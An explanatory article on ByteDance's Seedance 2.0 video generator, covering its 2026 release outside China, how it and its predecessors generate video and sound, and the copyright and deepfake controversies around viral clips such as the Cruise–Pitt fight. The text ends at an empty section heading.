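# Seedance 2.0: ByteDance's video generator and its release outside China

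## What Seedance 2.0 is and what happened in 2026

On 26 March 2026 the video editing app CapCut announced that some of its paying users in Africa, South America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia could use Seedance 2.0, an AI model that makes short videos with sound. ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, owns both the app and the model. It had released Seedance 2.0 in China in February, and Hollywood studios threatened legal action within days. Free Malaysia Today's *ByteDance quietly rolls out Seedance 2.0 globally* names Disney, Paramount, Warner Bros and Netflix among them, and mentions press reports from earlier in March that the backlash had led ByteDance to pause the foreign launch. It was unclear whether ByteDance had settled anything with the studios by the time of CapCut's announcement. CapCut did not list the United States among the markets.

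CapCut first released the model to certain users in seven countries in Southeast Asia and Latin America, then expanded the release in late March. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) dates the expansion to 25 March, a day earlier than the press did, possibly because of the time difference between America and Asia. American users got the model on 7 April, according to the same page.

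### What a video generator does

Seedance 2.0 is ByteDance's video generator. It takes a text prompt, along with any files the user adds, and produces a clip of 4 to 15 seconds with a matching soundtrack, which can include speech, sound effects and music. A clip can contain several shots. The technical report *Seedance 2.0*, which ByteDance's researchers published in April 2026, gives the resolution as 480p or 720p, meaning 480 or 720 pixels along the shorter side of the picture. Full high-definition video has 1,080.

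A prompt can be a few words long or as detailed as a shooting script. One sample prompt in ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) describes a pair of figure skaters. It opens with a low shot of blades and ice shavings, then the man drifts off his axis during a spin, the woman steadies him with a look, and they finish with a synchronised jump. The prompt also specifies the colour of the woman's dress. Another sample is mostly about sound, with a pair of hands scratching frosted glass, rubbing plush fabric and pinching bubble wrap, and no music.

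Text-to-video generates a video from words alone. In image-to-video, the user also supplies a starting picture and describes what should happen in it. In ByteDance's example, a girl hangs up her laundry, takes another garment from the bucket and shakes it out.

In reference-to-video, the user supplies images, clips or sounds for the model to imitate or reuse. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips at once, and the user explains in the prompt what each file is for. In one of ByteDance's examples, the first image holds the storyboard and camera movements, the second shows the character, the third the setting and the fourth the props, and the model has to make a 15-second film from them. The model can also take a way of moving or a visual effect from a clip, and a voice or a rhythm from a recording. Users can also upload a finished clip and ask the model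 to replace a character in it or continue the scene.

The model alarmed Hollywood partly because users can upload a photograph of a film star or a scene from a studio's film.

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which produce images or video by removing noise step by step from a random start. To train one, engineers add varying amounts of random noise to real videos, up to nearly pure static, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise in each. The trained model can then start from pure static and remove a little noise at a time, guided by the prompt at every step, until a new video is left. Because the start is random, the same prompt usually gives a different clip each time. ByteDance has not disclosed Seedance 2.0's architecture, size or training data, as the newsletter The Batch noted in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, so it is hard to say from outside how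 closely the model fits this account in its details.

People use the model through an app or a website. Companies can also pay to use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send prompts and files to ByteDance's servers and get clips back. An advertising agency could use this to generate hundreds of clips automatically. A business can also build its own video service on the API, as Higgsfield.ai has done, and its customers then use Seedance 2.0 without dealing with ByteDance.

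### ByteDance's names

ByteDance uses different brands in China and abroad, and the model has names from both sets. ByteDance's research team, Seed, built it. Seed also makes Seedream, which generates still images, and the language models behind Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot in China. One family of those language models, Seed 2.0, is easy to confuse with Seedance 2.0 but is a separate product. Its announcement, ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), came out on 14 February, two days after the one for Seedance 2.0.

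| What it is | Name in China | Name abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Website and app for making images and video | Jimeng | Dreamina |
| Video editing app | Jianying | CapCut |
| Cloud business that sells the API | Volcano Engine | BytePlus |
| The model itself | Seedance 2.0 | Dreamina Seedance 2.0 |

In China, ByteDance offered the model through Doubao, Jimeng and Volcano Engine. Abroad, it reached most consumers first through CapCut, which said that Dreamina and Pippit, a marketing tool for businesses, would get it too. VideoAge International reported that ByteDance's August agreement with the studios' trade body covers image and video models offered by CapCut, Dreamina, TikTok and TikTok's American joint venture.

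The model probably has two names because of branding. In China, ByteDance uses Doubao as the family name for all its models, including video models, according to Wallstreetcn's *Seedance 2.0 Officially Opens with 120 Trillion Tokens as a Base* (2026). The model's identifier on Volcano Engine therefore begins with "doubao-seedance-2-0". Abroad, ByteDance instead put Dreamina, the name of its image and video site, in front. It did the same with the successor, which CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) calls "Dreamina Seedance 2.5".

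ByteDance treats "Seedance 2.0" and "Dreamina Seedance 2.0" as the same model. Its technical report on Seedance 2.0 presents the public ratings of "Dreamina Seedance 2.0" as the model's own results. But the products that use the model differ, so a test of what one app allows is weak evidence about the others. CapCut launched the model with a block on uploads that show real faces, and in April The Batch found it unclear whether CapCut's safeguards also covered clips that people made through other companies' services.

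### Copyright, likeness and the letters

According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), Hollywood industry organisations said that Seedance 2.0 "blatantly" violated copyright and that it used the likeness of actors and others without permission. Copyright and likeness are separate rights, usually held by different people.

Copyright protects creative works such as films, scripts and songs and, in American law, sufficiently distinctive characters. The studio normally owns the copyright in a Hollywood film. Likeness means a real person's recognisable face, body or voice. Copyright does not cover a face, and the right to object to its use belongs to the person, in the United States mostly under state laws, which vary.

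The best-known Seedance clip, in which Tom Cruise fights Brad Pitt, mainly raises the problem of likeness. If the scene copies no existing film, the two actors have a grievance but a studio may not. With a masked superhero, the grievance is the studio's, since it owns the character and no actor is recognisable under the mask. Many clips raise both problems, such as those showing a known actor in the costume of a famous role. ByteDance needed separate safeguards for the two. CapCut's block on real faces doesn't cover cartoon characters, for which the company said it was using other technology.

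In their copyright complaint, the studios objected to clips that copied their characters and demanded that ByteDance stop training its models on their films. Anyone can check for copied characters by looking at the clips, but it is much harder to establish that the models were trained on the films while ByteDance keeps its training data secret. Whether such training breaks the law depends on the country. In the United States, the argument is largely about fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

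The studios made their demands in cease-and-desist letters. Lawyers write these letters to formally demand that the recipient stop an alleged violation, either before a lawsuit or in place of one. No court is involved, and ignoring a letter is not in itself illegal. But if the sender sues later, the letter helps to show that the recipient knew about the problem and carried on, and American copyright law allows higher damages for wilful infringement. A letter can also start a negotiation.

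The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the major Hollywood studios and Netflix, sent its own letter on 20 February. It was the association's first such letter to a major AI firm, Axios (2026) reported. The MPA alleged "pervasive and widespread infringement", gave examples, and told ByteDance to confirm in writing by 27 February what it had done about them. The talks that followed led to an agreement in August, without a court ruling on the allegations.

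### Timeline

- June 2025: ByteDance released Seedance 1.0.
- December 2025: ByteDance released Seedance 1.5 Pro, which generates sound together with the picture.
- 12 February 2026: ByteDance Seed published its announcement of Seedance 2.0, which it had released in China earlier in the month.
- 13 February 2026: Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent theirs within the week.
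- 16 February 2026: ByteDance said it was taking steps to "strengthen current safeguards", as reported in SpaceDaily's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026).
- 20 February 2026: The MPA sent its letter.
- 17 March 2026: Two US senators, Peter Welch and Marsha Blackburn, called on ByteDance to shut the model down, in the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026).
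- 24 March 2026: OpenAI said it was closing Sora, its rival video service.
- 26 March 2026: CapCut announced the wider release outside China.
- 2 April 2026: Volcano Engine opened a public test of the API to businesses in China.
- 7 April 2026: CapCut extended the model to the United States.
- 14 April 2026: Volcano Engine opened the API fully in China and BytePlus launched it abroad, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026).
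- 31 July 2026: ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5, the subject of ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).
- 17 August 2026: ByteDance and the MPA signed an agreement on copyright safeguards for Seedance and Seedream, as reported in Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026).
- 22 October 2026: ByteDance began a trial of Seedance 2.5 in 4K, a resolution that professional film work often requires. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) covers the trial.
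- 16 November 2026: ByteDance opened the API for the 4K version to customers generally, according to DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*.
- 30 November 2026: The film-maker Junie Lau wrote on social media that Seedance 3.0 would arrive in late December. ByteDance had announced no date, as TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) points out.

Seedance 2.5 builds on the design of 2.0 and doubles the length of a single clip to 30 seconds. It accepts up to 50 reference files, up from 15, and lets users edit part of a clip by specifying timestamps. ByteDance released it 17 days before signing its agreement with the MPA. The 4K trials with film studios in the autumn used 2.5, so their results are not evidence of what Seedance 2.0 could do.

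## How the model turns a prompt into video and sound

ByteDance has published little about how Seedance 2.0 works. Its April technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, consists mostly of test results. It describes the design only as a "unified, highly efficient, and large-scale architecture" that generates sound and picture jointly. It leaves out the training data, the training method and the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the neural network). In its launch post, ByteDance Seed also called the architecture "sparse" without explaining the word. Engineers use it for networks that skip most of the comparisons between parts of a video, and for those that use only some of their parameters at a time. Both designs save computing power.

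Scenario, a company that offers the model to its customers, says in its guide *Seedance 2.0* that the model has 4.5 billion parameters. Neither ByteDance's report nor its launch post gives that number.

ByteDance was more open about the two earlier models. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), by Yu Gao, Haoyuan Guo, Tuyen Hoang and colleagues, describes the whole method from data collection to the finished clip. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), by Heyi Chen, Siyan Chen, Xin Chen and colleagues, outlines how ByteDance added sound. Much of this probably carried over to 2.0, since ByteDance presents the series as the steady development of one unified architecture, but nobody outside the company can confirm which parts did.

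### Seedance 1.0: data and captions

ByteDance collected videos from what it called public and licensed repositories. It did not name the repositories or give the total amount of video. Its training data later became part of the dispute with the Hollywood studios.

Software cut the videos into clips of up to 12 seconds, each with one or more shots. It cropped out logos, watermarks and subtitles where it could, and discarded blurry, shaky or static clips. Other programs screened for pornography, explicit violence and child exploitation. When several clips were nearly identical, ByteDance kept only the one with the highest quality score. It also removed some clips of common subjects and looked for more footage of rare ones.

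Each clip then needed a caption, because a video model learns what words mean from captioned examples. ByteDance trained a captioning model on descriptions people had written in Chinese and English. This model produced long captions that covered actions, camera movements and other changes in the clip, as well as the characters' appearance, the setting and the visual style.

Users' prompts are usually short, so a language model rewrote each one as a detailed caption before the video model received it. ByteDance built this rewriter from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba. The first version sometimes changed what the user had asked for, and ByteDance corrected this by training it on pairs of good and bad rewrites. The rewriter partly explains how a prompt of a few words can produce an elaborate scene. If a user asks only for a girl hanging up laundry, the rewriter can add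 details of the light, the clothes and the camera angle.

### Seedance 1.0: compression and the transformer

Raw video contains too many numbers for a diffusion model to process efficiently. ByteDance therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the video and a decoder restores it. With three colour values per pixel, a block of 16 by 16 pixels across four frames holds 3,072 numbers, which the encoder reduces to 48, or one sixty-fourth as many. The diffusion model works entirely on this compressed version, and the decoder converts the result back into pixels. The decoder's quality limits how sharp and realistic the final clip can be.

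The encoder processes the first frame alone and each later frame using only that frame and the ones before it. It can therefore treat a photograph as a one-frame video, which let ByteDance train the same model on photographs and films.

A diffusion transformer removes the noise. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Their central operation, attention, lets each part of the input draw on information from other parts, but the computation required rises steeply with the input's length. A five-second clip of 864 by 480 pixels, at 24 frames per second, still has about 50,000 positions after compression. Comparing every position with every other would mean about 2.5 billion comparisons in each layer.

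ByteDance reduced this by using two types of layer. Spatial layers keep each frame coherent by comparing positions within it, which takes about 81 million comparisons for the same clip. These layers also take in the caption. Temporal layers keep objects and movements consistent from one frame to the next by comparing positions across frames, but only within small windows of the picture.

One network learned both text-to-video and image-to-video. During training, ByteDance attached a second set of frames to the noisy video, along with a mask marking which frames the model had to follow. For text-to-video, these frames were all blank, so the model had only the caption to work from. For image-to-video, the first frame was a clean picture that the model had to animate. Image-to-video made up 20% of the tasks at first and 40% in a later stage, when some captions described only the movement because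 the picture already showed everything else.

For clips with several shots, ByteDance wrote a separate caption for each shot and numbered the positions in text and video so the network could match them. The model generates all the shots together, which helps a character look the same after a cut. Seedance 2.0 also generates its shots and cuts in a single pass, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

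Training started with 256-pixel still images because they take little compute to process. ByteDance then added clips of 3 to 12 seconds at 12 frames per second, raised the resolution to 640 pixels, and finally moved to 24 frames per second. The finished model produced video at 480p. A second diffusion model, the refiner, enlarged it to 720p or 1080p and added detail.

### The training objective

ByteDance trained Seedance 1.0 with flow matching, a form of diffusion training in which the network learns the direction that leads from a clean video to pure noise. At generation time, the model follows that direction backwards. In its standard form, training minimises this quantity:

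$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2\,\right],\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$$

- $x_0$ is a compressed training clip.
- $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size.
- $t$ is the share of noise in the mixture, from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise).
- $x_t$ is the mixture of clip and noise that the network receives.
- $c$ is the caption, plus any frames that the user would supply.
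- $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
- $\epsilon-x_0$ is the correct answer, known as the velocity.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many clips, noise samples and values of $t$.

The double bars with the small 2 measure the squared distance between the prediction and the correct answer.

Suppose one number in a compressed clip is 0.8, the noise for it is −0.4, and $t$ is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.2 and the correct velocity is −1.2. If the network predicts −1.2, subtracting half of that from 0.2 recovers the original 0.8. But the network receives only the mixture, not the 0.8 or the −0.4, so it has to infer the velocity from the surrounding numbers and the caption. To do this well across millions of examples, it has to learn what videos normally look like and how things in them move.

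Generation runs in steps from $t=1$ down to $t=0$. Video generation is slow because each step requires a full pass through the network to predict the velocity.

ByteDance drew $t$ from a logit-normal distribution, which in its usual form favours middle values over those that leave a video nearly clean or turn it almost entirely into noise. For longer and sharper videos, ByteDance shifted the values towards more noise. Neighbouring pixels and frames in such videos repeat much of the same information, so a small amount of noise hides very little.

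### Seedance 1.0: human preferences and speed

A model trained this way imitates its data, including the mediocre parts. ByteDance next trained the model on a small, carefully chosen set of videos with captions that people had checked. It sorted the videos into several hundred categories by style, type of motion and other features, trained separate copies of the model on different parts of the set, and merged the copies into one.

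The next stage used human preferences. From a mix of generated and other videos, people picked the best and worst on one quality at a time, such as motion. The best also had to be at least as good as the worst on the other qualities. ByteDance used these choices to train three reward models, networks that predict how people would judge a clip. The first scored how well the clip matched the prompt and whether bodies and objects held their shape, the second scored motion, and the third scored the beauty of selected still frames. ByteDance then adjusted the video model directly to raise the combined score, which it found more effective than three common alternatives, and repeated the process over several rounds.

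ByteDance sped up Seedance 1.0 through distillation, which trains a "student" network to reach in a few steps roughly the result that the original reaches in many. The first technique split the path from noise to video into segments and trained the student to cover each in fewer steps, which made generation about four times as fast. Further distillation, a smaller decoder and less precise arithmetic brought the total speedup to more than tenfold. The model could then make a five-second 1080p clip in 41.4 seconds on an Nvidia L20, a data-centre chip.

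### Seedance 1.5 Pro: adding sound

A simple way to add sound is to generate a silent video and give it to a second model. The second model can add the sound of a footstep when a foot lands, but it can't change the picture. If a line of dialogue lasts longer than the mouth moves, the result looks like bad dubbing.

Seedance 1.5 Pro generates video and sound at the same time. Its dual-branch diffusion transformer has one branch for each, connected by a joint module. Both start as random noise, and each can influence the other before either is final. The timing of a sentence can guide the speaker's lip movements, and the moment a glass hits the floor can determine when the crash is heard.

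ByteDance has not published the details of the joint module, but it said the design builds on MMDiT, an architecture from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. MMDiT gives text and pictures separate weights but lets them exchange information through shared attention. Seedance 1.5 Pro probably treats sound similarly, giving it its own weights.

ByteDance trained the model on a mix of tasks, some with sound and some without, that started from text or a picture. It expanded the captions to describe sound and added sound quality to the preference training. Distillation and other optimisations again made generation more than ten times as fast.

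### What the earlier models don't explain

According to The Batch, Seedance 2.0 moved from parallel streams to joint generation within a unified system. ByteDance hasn't said whether 2.0 still uses the two branches in some form.

The larger gap is that ByteDance has not explained how the network takes in reference inputs, the main advance in 2.0, or what examples it learned this from. The reports on the earlier models cover generation from text and a starting picture, but not from a dance clip or a recorded voice. The masking method in Seedance 1.0 works for a picture with a fixed place in the video, such as the first frame, but a reference photograph has no fixed place. The model has to take a character's appearance from the photograph and show that character from other angles and in a different setting, possibly without ever reproducing the photograph itself.

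ByteDance says that when tuning Seedance 2.0, it had evaluators try to tell the model's clips from real footage and used the results to improve how the videos looked.

### Specification

| Feature | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Clip length | 4 to 15 seconds |
| Resolution at launch | 480p and 720p |
| Picture shapes | Six, from 21:9 widescreen to 9:16 vertical |
| Reference inputs | Up to 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio files |
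| Sound | Two-channel, with speech, effects and music together |
| Quicker version | Seedance 2.0 Fast |

With two channels, the sound of a car can move from the left speaker to the right. ByteDance describes the Fast version only as an accelerated variant for when waiting time matters. More aggressive distillation would be one way to build it.

ByteDance added 4K output with 10-bit colour to Seedance 2.0 in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation*. Ten bits allow 1,024 levels of each primary colour, compared with 256 for the usual eight, which reduces banding in skies and shadows. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 Mini the same month, which Dreamina's *Seedance 2.0 Mini Review* (2026) describes as a lightweight option for faster work. Mini costs about half as much as the standard model and outputs video at up to 720p,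 according to APIYI, which resells access to ByteDance's models.

Companies that offer the model also set their own limits. Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026), a guide for users of its Firefly software, lists a maximum of 12 reference files, although the separate limits for images, clips and audio add up to 15. The internet company Cloudflare allows clips of up to 12 seconds and up to four reference images, according to its documentation page *Seedance 2.0*, and doesn't let customers combine reference images with 1080p output.

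### Reference, editing and extension tasks

ByteDance's technical report lists 22 combinations of task and input, of which Seedance 2.0 supports 20. They fall into six groups.

| Task | What the user supplies | What the model makes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject reference | An image or clip of a character or object, sometimes with a voice | A new video with the same subject |
| Motion reference | A clip of a movement, sometimes with a picture of a new subject | A video that copies the movement |
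| Effects or creative reference | A clip with a visual effect or creative idea, sometimes with a picture | A new scene that uses it |
| Style reference | An image or clip in the desired style, sometimes with a subject | A new video in that style |
| Editing | A finished clip and an instruction, sometimes with a picture | The same clip with the requested change |
| Continuation and extension | A finished clip, sometimes with a picture of a subject | More of the story, or footage that joins on to the clip |

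An extension can go before the original clip as well as after it, and users can combine tasks.

The two unsupported combinations are a subject clip with its own sound plus a separate audio file, and editing the sound of an existing video. The report is inconsistent on the second, because it also lists audio among the things ByteDance's editing tests cover. Users therefore can't count on the model to replace only the dialogue in a finished clip.

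### A worked example

Suppose a user wants a cartoon scarecrow to dance to a song. The scarecrow has a sack for a head and no face. The user has a drawing of it, a clip of a person dancing and a 12-second piece of the song.

In Adobe Firefly, the three files become Image1, Video1 and Audio1 when the user uploads them. The prompt might read, "The scarecrow in @Image1 performs the dance in @Video1 to the music in @Audio1, on an empty railway platform at night." Firefly rejects reference images and videos that show real human faces, so the user picks a dance clip filmed from behind. The clip must also be 2 to 15 seconds long, according to the documentation of AI Router, another reseller. The song couldn't be the only reference, because at least one image or video is required, according to APIYI's documentation.

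The drawing controls what the scarecrow looks like. It may also set the style of the whole video, since the prompt doesn't specify whether the platform should look drawn or real. The dance clip supplies the steps and their order, but it also contains a dancer, a room and a camera movement, which the model should leave out unless the user asks for them. The song supplies the rhythm and the character of the music. The railway platform comes only from the prompt, so the model has to invent any details the prompt leaves out.

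These inputs conflict. The dancer has knees and elbows, while the scarecrow may have short, stiff limbs made of sticks. The model has to either stretch the scarecrow to copy the exact positions of the dancer's hands and feet, or keep the scarecrow's proportions and adapt the steps. The drawing also shows only the front, so when the dancer turns round, the model must generate a back for the scarecrow and keep it the same at the next turn.

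The timing may not match either. If the dancer moves at 100 beats a minute and the song has 120, a 12-second clip contains 20 beats of dancing and 24 of music. The model has to speed up the dance by a fifth, add steps or let the feet miss the beat. It also has to ignore any music in the dance clip. If the song has vocals, the model might add a mouth to the scarecrow, which has none. The prompt can prevent that by stating that the voice comes from off screen.

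The model generates its own soundtrack, so the user may get music that resembles the song rather than the exact recording. Anyone who needs the original can add it afterwards in an editing app, though the steps may no longer fit the beat. Combining a picture with a sound was one of the model's weaker tasks in ByteDance's own tests.

The user could instead upload the drawing as the first frame. The video should then open on that picture, including its background and pose, and the railway platform would have to appear later. Even then, the opening may not match the drawing exactly. In ByteDance's tests of copying a movement, Seedance 2.0 changed the first frame more than Kling 3 Omni, a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, but reproduced the movement better.

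Adobe suggests trying ideas at 480p with the Fast version before making the final clip with the standard one. Users can also enter a seed, a number that makes repeated attempts come out alike, probably by fixing the random noise the model starts from. They can then keep the same seed, change one phrase of the prompt, and see more clearly what difference it made.

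## The February 2026 launch in China and the clips that spread

ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 for testing on its Jimeng site on Saturday 7 February 2026 and officially launched it on Thursday 12 February, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*. Some outlets give other release dates, including CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, which reported Monday 9 February. By the official launch, the topic had more than 70 million views on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X.

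ByteDance let people in gradually. Users spent points to make clips, and more expensive memberships gave them faster processing, higher resolution and lip-syncing. On 16 February, the news agency AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, still described the model as a limited test version available only in China. CapCut's foreign release came more than a month later. The state-backed newspaper Global Times had claimed on 11 February that the release was simultaneous in China and abroad, citing a trial homepage in nine languages, but a translated homepage doesn't show that people abroad could use the model. A few foreigners did get access in February, including the Irish film-maker who made the most famous clip.

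Seedance 2.0 launched just before the Chinese New Year holiday, when China's technology companies compete for new AI users, according to Asia Society's *China 5*. Kuaishou had released version 3.0 of its rival model, Kling, earlier in the month. Kling had brought in more than $20 million in December, according to Caixin Global (2026), so there was already a paying market for AI video. After Seedance 2.0 appeared, shares in COL Group and at least one other Chinese media company rose by the maximum the stock exchange allows in a day.

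ByteDance said it had designed the model for professional film, e-commerce and advertising, Baptista reported for Reuters in *ByteDance's AI Video Generator Creates Another DeepSeek Moment* (2026). In its news release, the company promised users the control of a "true 'director'". In the launch post, ByteDance Seed called some close-ups indistinguishable from real footage, but acknowledged that the model got written text wrong, had trouble keeping several characters consistent at once, and occasionally distorted sound.

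Some early press reports gave higher figures than ByteDance later did. TechNode (2026) wrote that the model produced video at 2K resolution, while the technical report in April gave a maximum of 720p. Several outlets, including China Daily (Cheng, 2026, *Seedance 2.0 signals big shift in AI sector*), said that a clip with multiple shots took about 60 seconds to make.

### A voice from a photograph

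The first controversy began in China on the third day of testing, when Pan Tianhong, founder of the technology and film channel MediaStorm, posted a review of the model. He had given it a photograph of his face but no recording of his voice, and the resulting clip had a voice almost identical to his. The model also recreated his office and showed what he looked like from behind. Pan called the results "terrifying", and the review drew millions of views.

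The same day, Jimeng's operators said they were making urgent changes in response to feedback and would stop accepting "real-human-like photos or videos" as reference subjects. The Jimeng and Doubao apps also began requiring users to record their own face and voice in a live check before making a digital double of themselves. Sixth Tone described the restrictions as temporary, but ByteDance blocked real faces again when it released the model abroad.

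TechNode warned that criminals could use such a feature for scams and fake news. How serious that risk was depends on where the voice came from. A photograph shows a person's approximate age, which helps in guessing a plausible voice, but it doesn't contain enough information to reproduce that person's actual voice or office. Most likely, the training data included some of Pan's many online videos, and the model learned to associate his face with his voice and surroundings. If so, the feature would work for celebrities and popular video-makers but not for someone who had never appeared in a video. Trying it with photographs of unknown people would test this. ByteDance has not said whether it trained the model on Pan's videos.

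The restriction covered uploaded pictures and clips. It wouldn't necessarily stop a user from generating a film star's likeness by typing the star's name, if the model had already learned what the star looked like.

### The fight between "Tom Cruise" and "Brad Pitt"

Ruairi Robinson, an Oscar-nominated director from Dublin, posted the Cruise–Pitt clip on X the day after Jimeng announced its restrictions, when it was 10 February in the United States and 11 February in Ireland. In the 15-second clip, the two stars fight on a crumbling rooftop at twilight, with sweeping camera movements, crisp sound effects and haunting music, according to The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026). "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," Robinson wrote in the post, which Kotaku (2026) reproduced.

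Robinson posted several more versions. In one, Pitt's double accuses Cruise's of killing Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Cruise's double replies that Epstein "knew too much about our Russia operations" and forces him to the ground. In other clips, the two doubles fight a robot, and Pitt's double fights a zombie ninja with a sword. Neither actor had commented publicly by 16 February, according to The New Daily (2026).

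Robinson told The Times that he had made the Epstein clip "as a dumb joke" and that his reaction to the result was "Oh shit" (*Why an Irish film-maker's AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified*, 2026). He also thought many people in the film industry had ignored what was coming. He asked why a Marvel production should spend seven months simulating a tidal wave on computers if a prompt could produce something comparable in minutes.

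His earlier work shows how large a change he was claiming. In April 2025, he told Promonews (2025) that his AI music video *Boots* had taken him two weeks of 16-hour days. He generated shots with Google's Veo 2, which couldn't keep a character looking the same, so he had to swap the singer's face in some of them. He then spent a week on lip-syncing and repairs in ordinary editing software. If two lines of text really produced the Cruise–Pitt fight, Seedance 2.0 did nearly all of this kind of work by itself.

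### Was it really a two-line prompt?

Aron Peterson, a software developer and writer who has worked in visual effects, suspected that Robinson's clip had started from existing footage, with pictures of the actors' faces added. On his blog, Shokunin Studio, he wrote that he had found footage on Seedance's website of two stuntmen performing the same fight in front of a green screen, which the site used to demonstrate an anime-style fight. Newsweek, Kotaku and The A.V. Club took up his argument, and the television writer David Slack called the clip "a con".

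Some of Peterson's evidence is weak. He pointed out that none of the punches land, which is how stunt performers avoid injuring each other, but a model that learned about fights from films would have learned from punches that miss. It would also have learned from films how a handheld camera moves, which Peterson thought a video generator couldn't reproduce realistically. He noted that this clip lacked the usual AI errors seen in other Seedance demonstrations, but Robinson could have made many clips and posted the best.

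The green-screen footage is much stronger evidence. Two fights are very unlikely to match move for move by chance, and Peterson published a video comparing them. However, The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* could not find the footage on the site, where links were broken and some examples may have been behind a paywall. Even a perfect match wouldn't establish which fight came first, because someone could have generated the two stuntmen using Robinson's video as the reference clip. The date the green-screen footage first went online would help settle this.

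Robinson's other versions give Peterson's theory some support. They had different dialogue and camera angles but the same setting and basic choreography, according to ARY News' *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt* (2026). A text prompt alone would normally produce a new fight each time, so Robinson may have used a reference video for some versions. But that video could have been his own first clip, which might still have come from text alone.

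Robinson's phrase "a 2 line prompt" describes only the text, so it would be literally true even if he had also uploaded a filmed fight and two photographs as reference files. Tilly (2026), in *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for “massive” copyright infringement*, reported that when critics attacked Robinson for making the clip, he asked whether he should "be killed for typing two lines and pressing a button". The Times repeated the two-line account in March. Neither his remark nor the Times article resolves Peterson's question about reference files.

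It is unclear from the evidence how Robinson made the clip, because Seedance 2.0 can generate a fight either from footage of a real one or from text alone. Robinson could largely clear this up by publishing the prompt and a screen recording of the original job that shows any uploaded files. Other users could then run the same prompt several times without reference files and see whether they got a fight of similar quality.

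The answer matters most to people who fear for their jobs. If Peterson is right, the AI replaced the stars, the set and the music, but the clip still needed two stunt performers, someone to plan the fight and someone to film it. If Robinson typed only two lines, the AI replaced those workers too. The answer makes little difference to Cruise and Pitt, because the clip uses their faces without permission either way.

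### Other clips

Many of the other popular clips put familiar characters into new stories. Users made alternative endings for *Game of Thrones* and *Stranger Things*, and showed the rappers Kendrick Lamar and Drake ending their feud on *The Tonight Show*. Samara, the murderous girl from the *Ring* films, climbed out of a television to stroke a cat. Another clip turned the characters from *Friends* into otters, a joke that works only if viewers can recognise each character in an animal's body.

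One Seedance clip showed Will Smith fighting a monster made of spaghetti, a reference to a crude 2023 AI video in which Smith ate spaghetti while his face kept changing shape. People have since recreated the 2023 video with new models as an informal test of video generators. The fight is harder to generate because two figures have to move and touch without merging.

The most ambitious clip in Baptista's report was a two-minute palace drama set in imperial China, starring the rapper Ye and Kim Kardashian. They spoke and sang in Mandarin, and about a million people watched it on Weibo. Seedance 2.0 makes at most 15 seconds of video at a time, so the film needed at least eight clips, which a person presumably chose and joined. The film is good evidence that the model could keep two faces recognisable from clip to clip and match lips to Chinese speech, but not that it could produce a two-minute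 story unaided.

Fans also made clips of fights between characters owned by different companies, such as Optimus Prime and Godzilla. Someone else recreated the look of the animated series *Arcane*. RTÉ (2026), Ireland's public broadcaster, reproduced a post that compared the result with the $250 million cost of the original. The comparison is misleading because the $250 million paid for two seasons, including the scripts, performances and visual style that the AI clip imitated.

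These clips are a poor guide to what an ordinary user would get, because people share their best results and a viral clip doesn't show how many attempts failed before it. The clips do show that in its first days the model readily generated famous people and characters. In response, the Motion Picture Association and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the model within the week, and Disney sent the first legal letter.

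### Reactions in Hollywood

Rhett Reese, who co-wrote the *Deadpool* films, responded to Robinson's clip by writing, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." His post became the most quoted reaction, and the Associated Press used it in the headline of its report, Ortutay (2026), *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates*. Reese expected that one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film as good as Hollywood's. He added that the film would be tremendous if that person had Christopher Nolan's talent and bad otherwise.

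He told The New York Times that the clip had sent a "cold shiver" up his spine and that he could see it "costing jobs all over the place". He also worried about his own job, because an AI screenplay would be cheaper than one of his.

Reese was reacting to where he thought the technology was heading, while the sceptics mostly judged the existing clips. Simu Liu, the star of Marvel's martial arts film *Shang-Chi*, thought the fight was terrible and said anyone who had watched a martial arts film would agree. Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on *Rick and Morty*, had seen many Seedance clips and found none of them moving or even provocative. She called such services "averaging machines" at best. Both sides could be right, because a model that is bad at storytelling can still be good enough for a studio that wants to save money on effects.

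### Reactions in China

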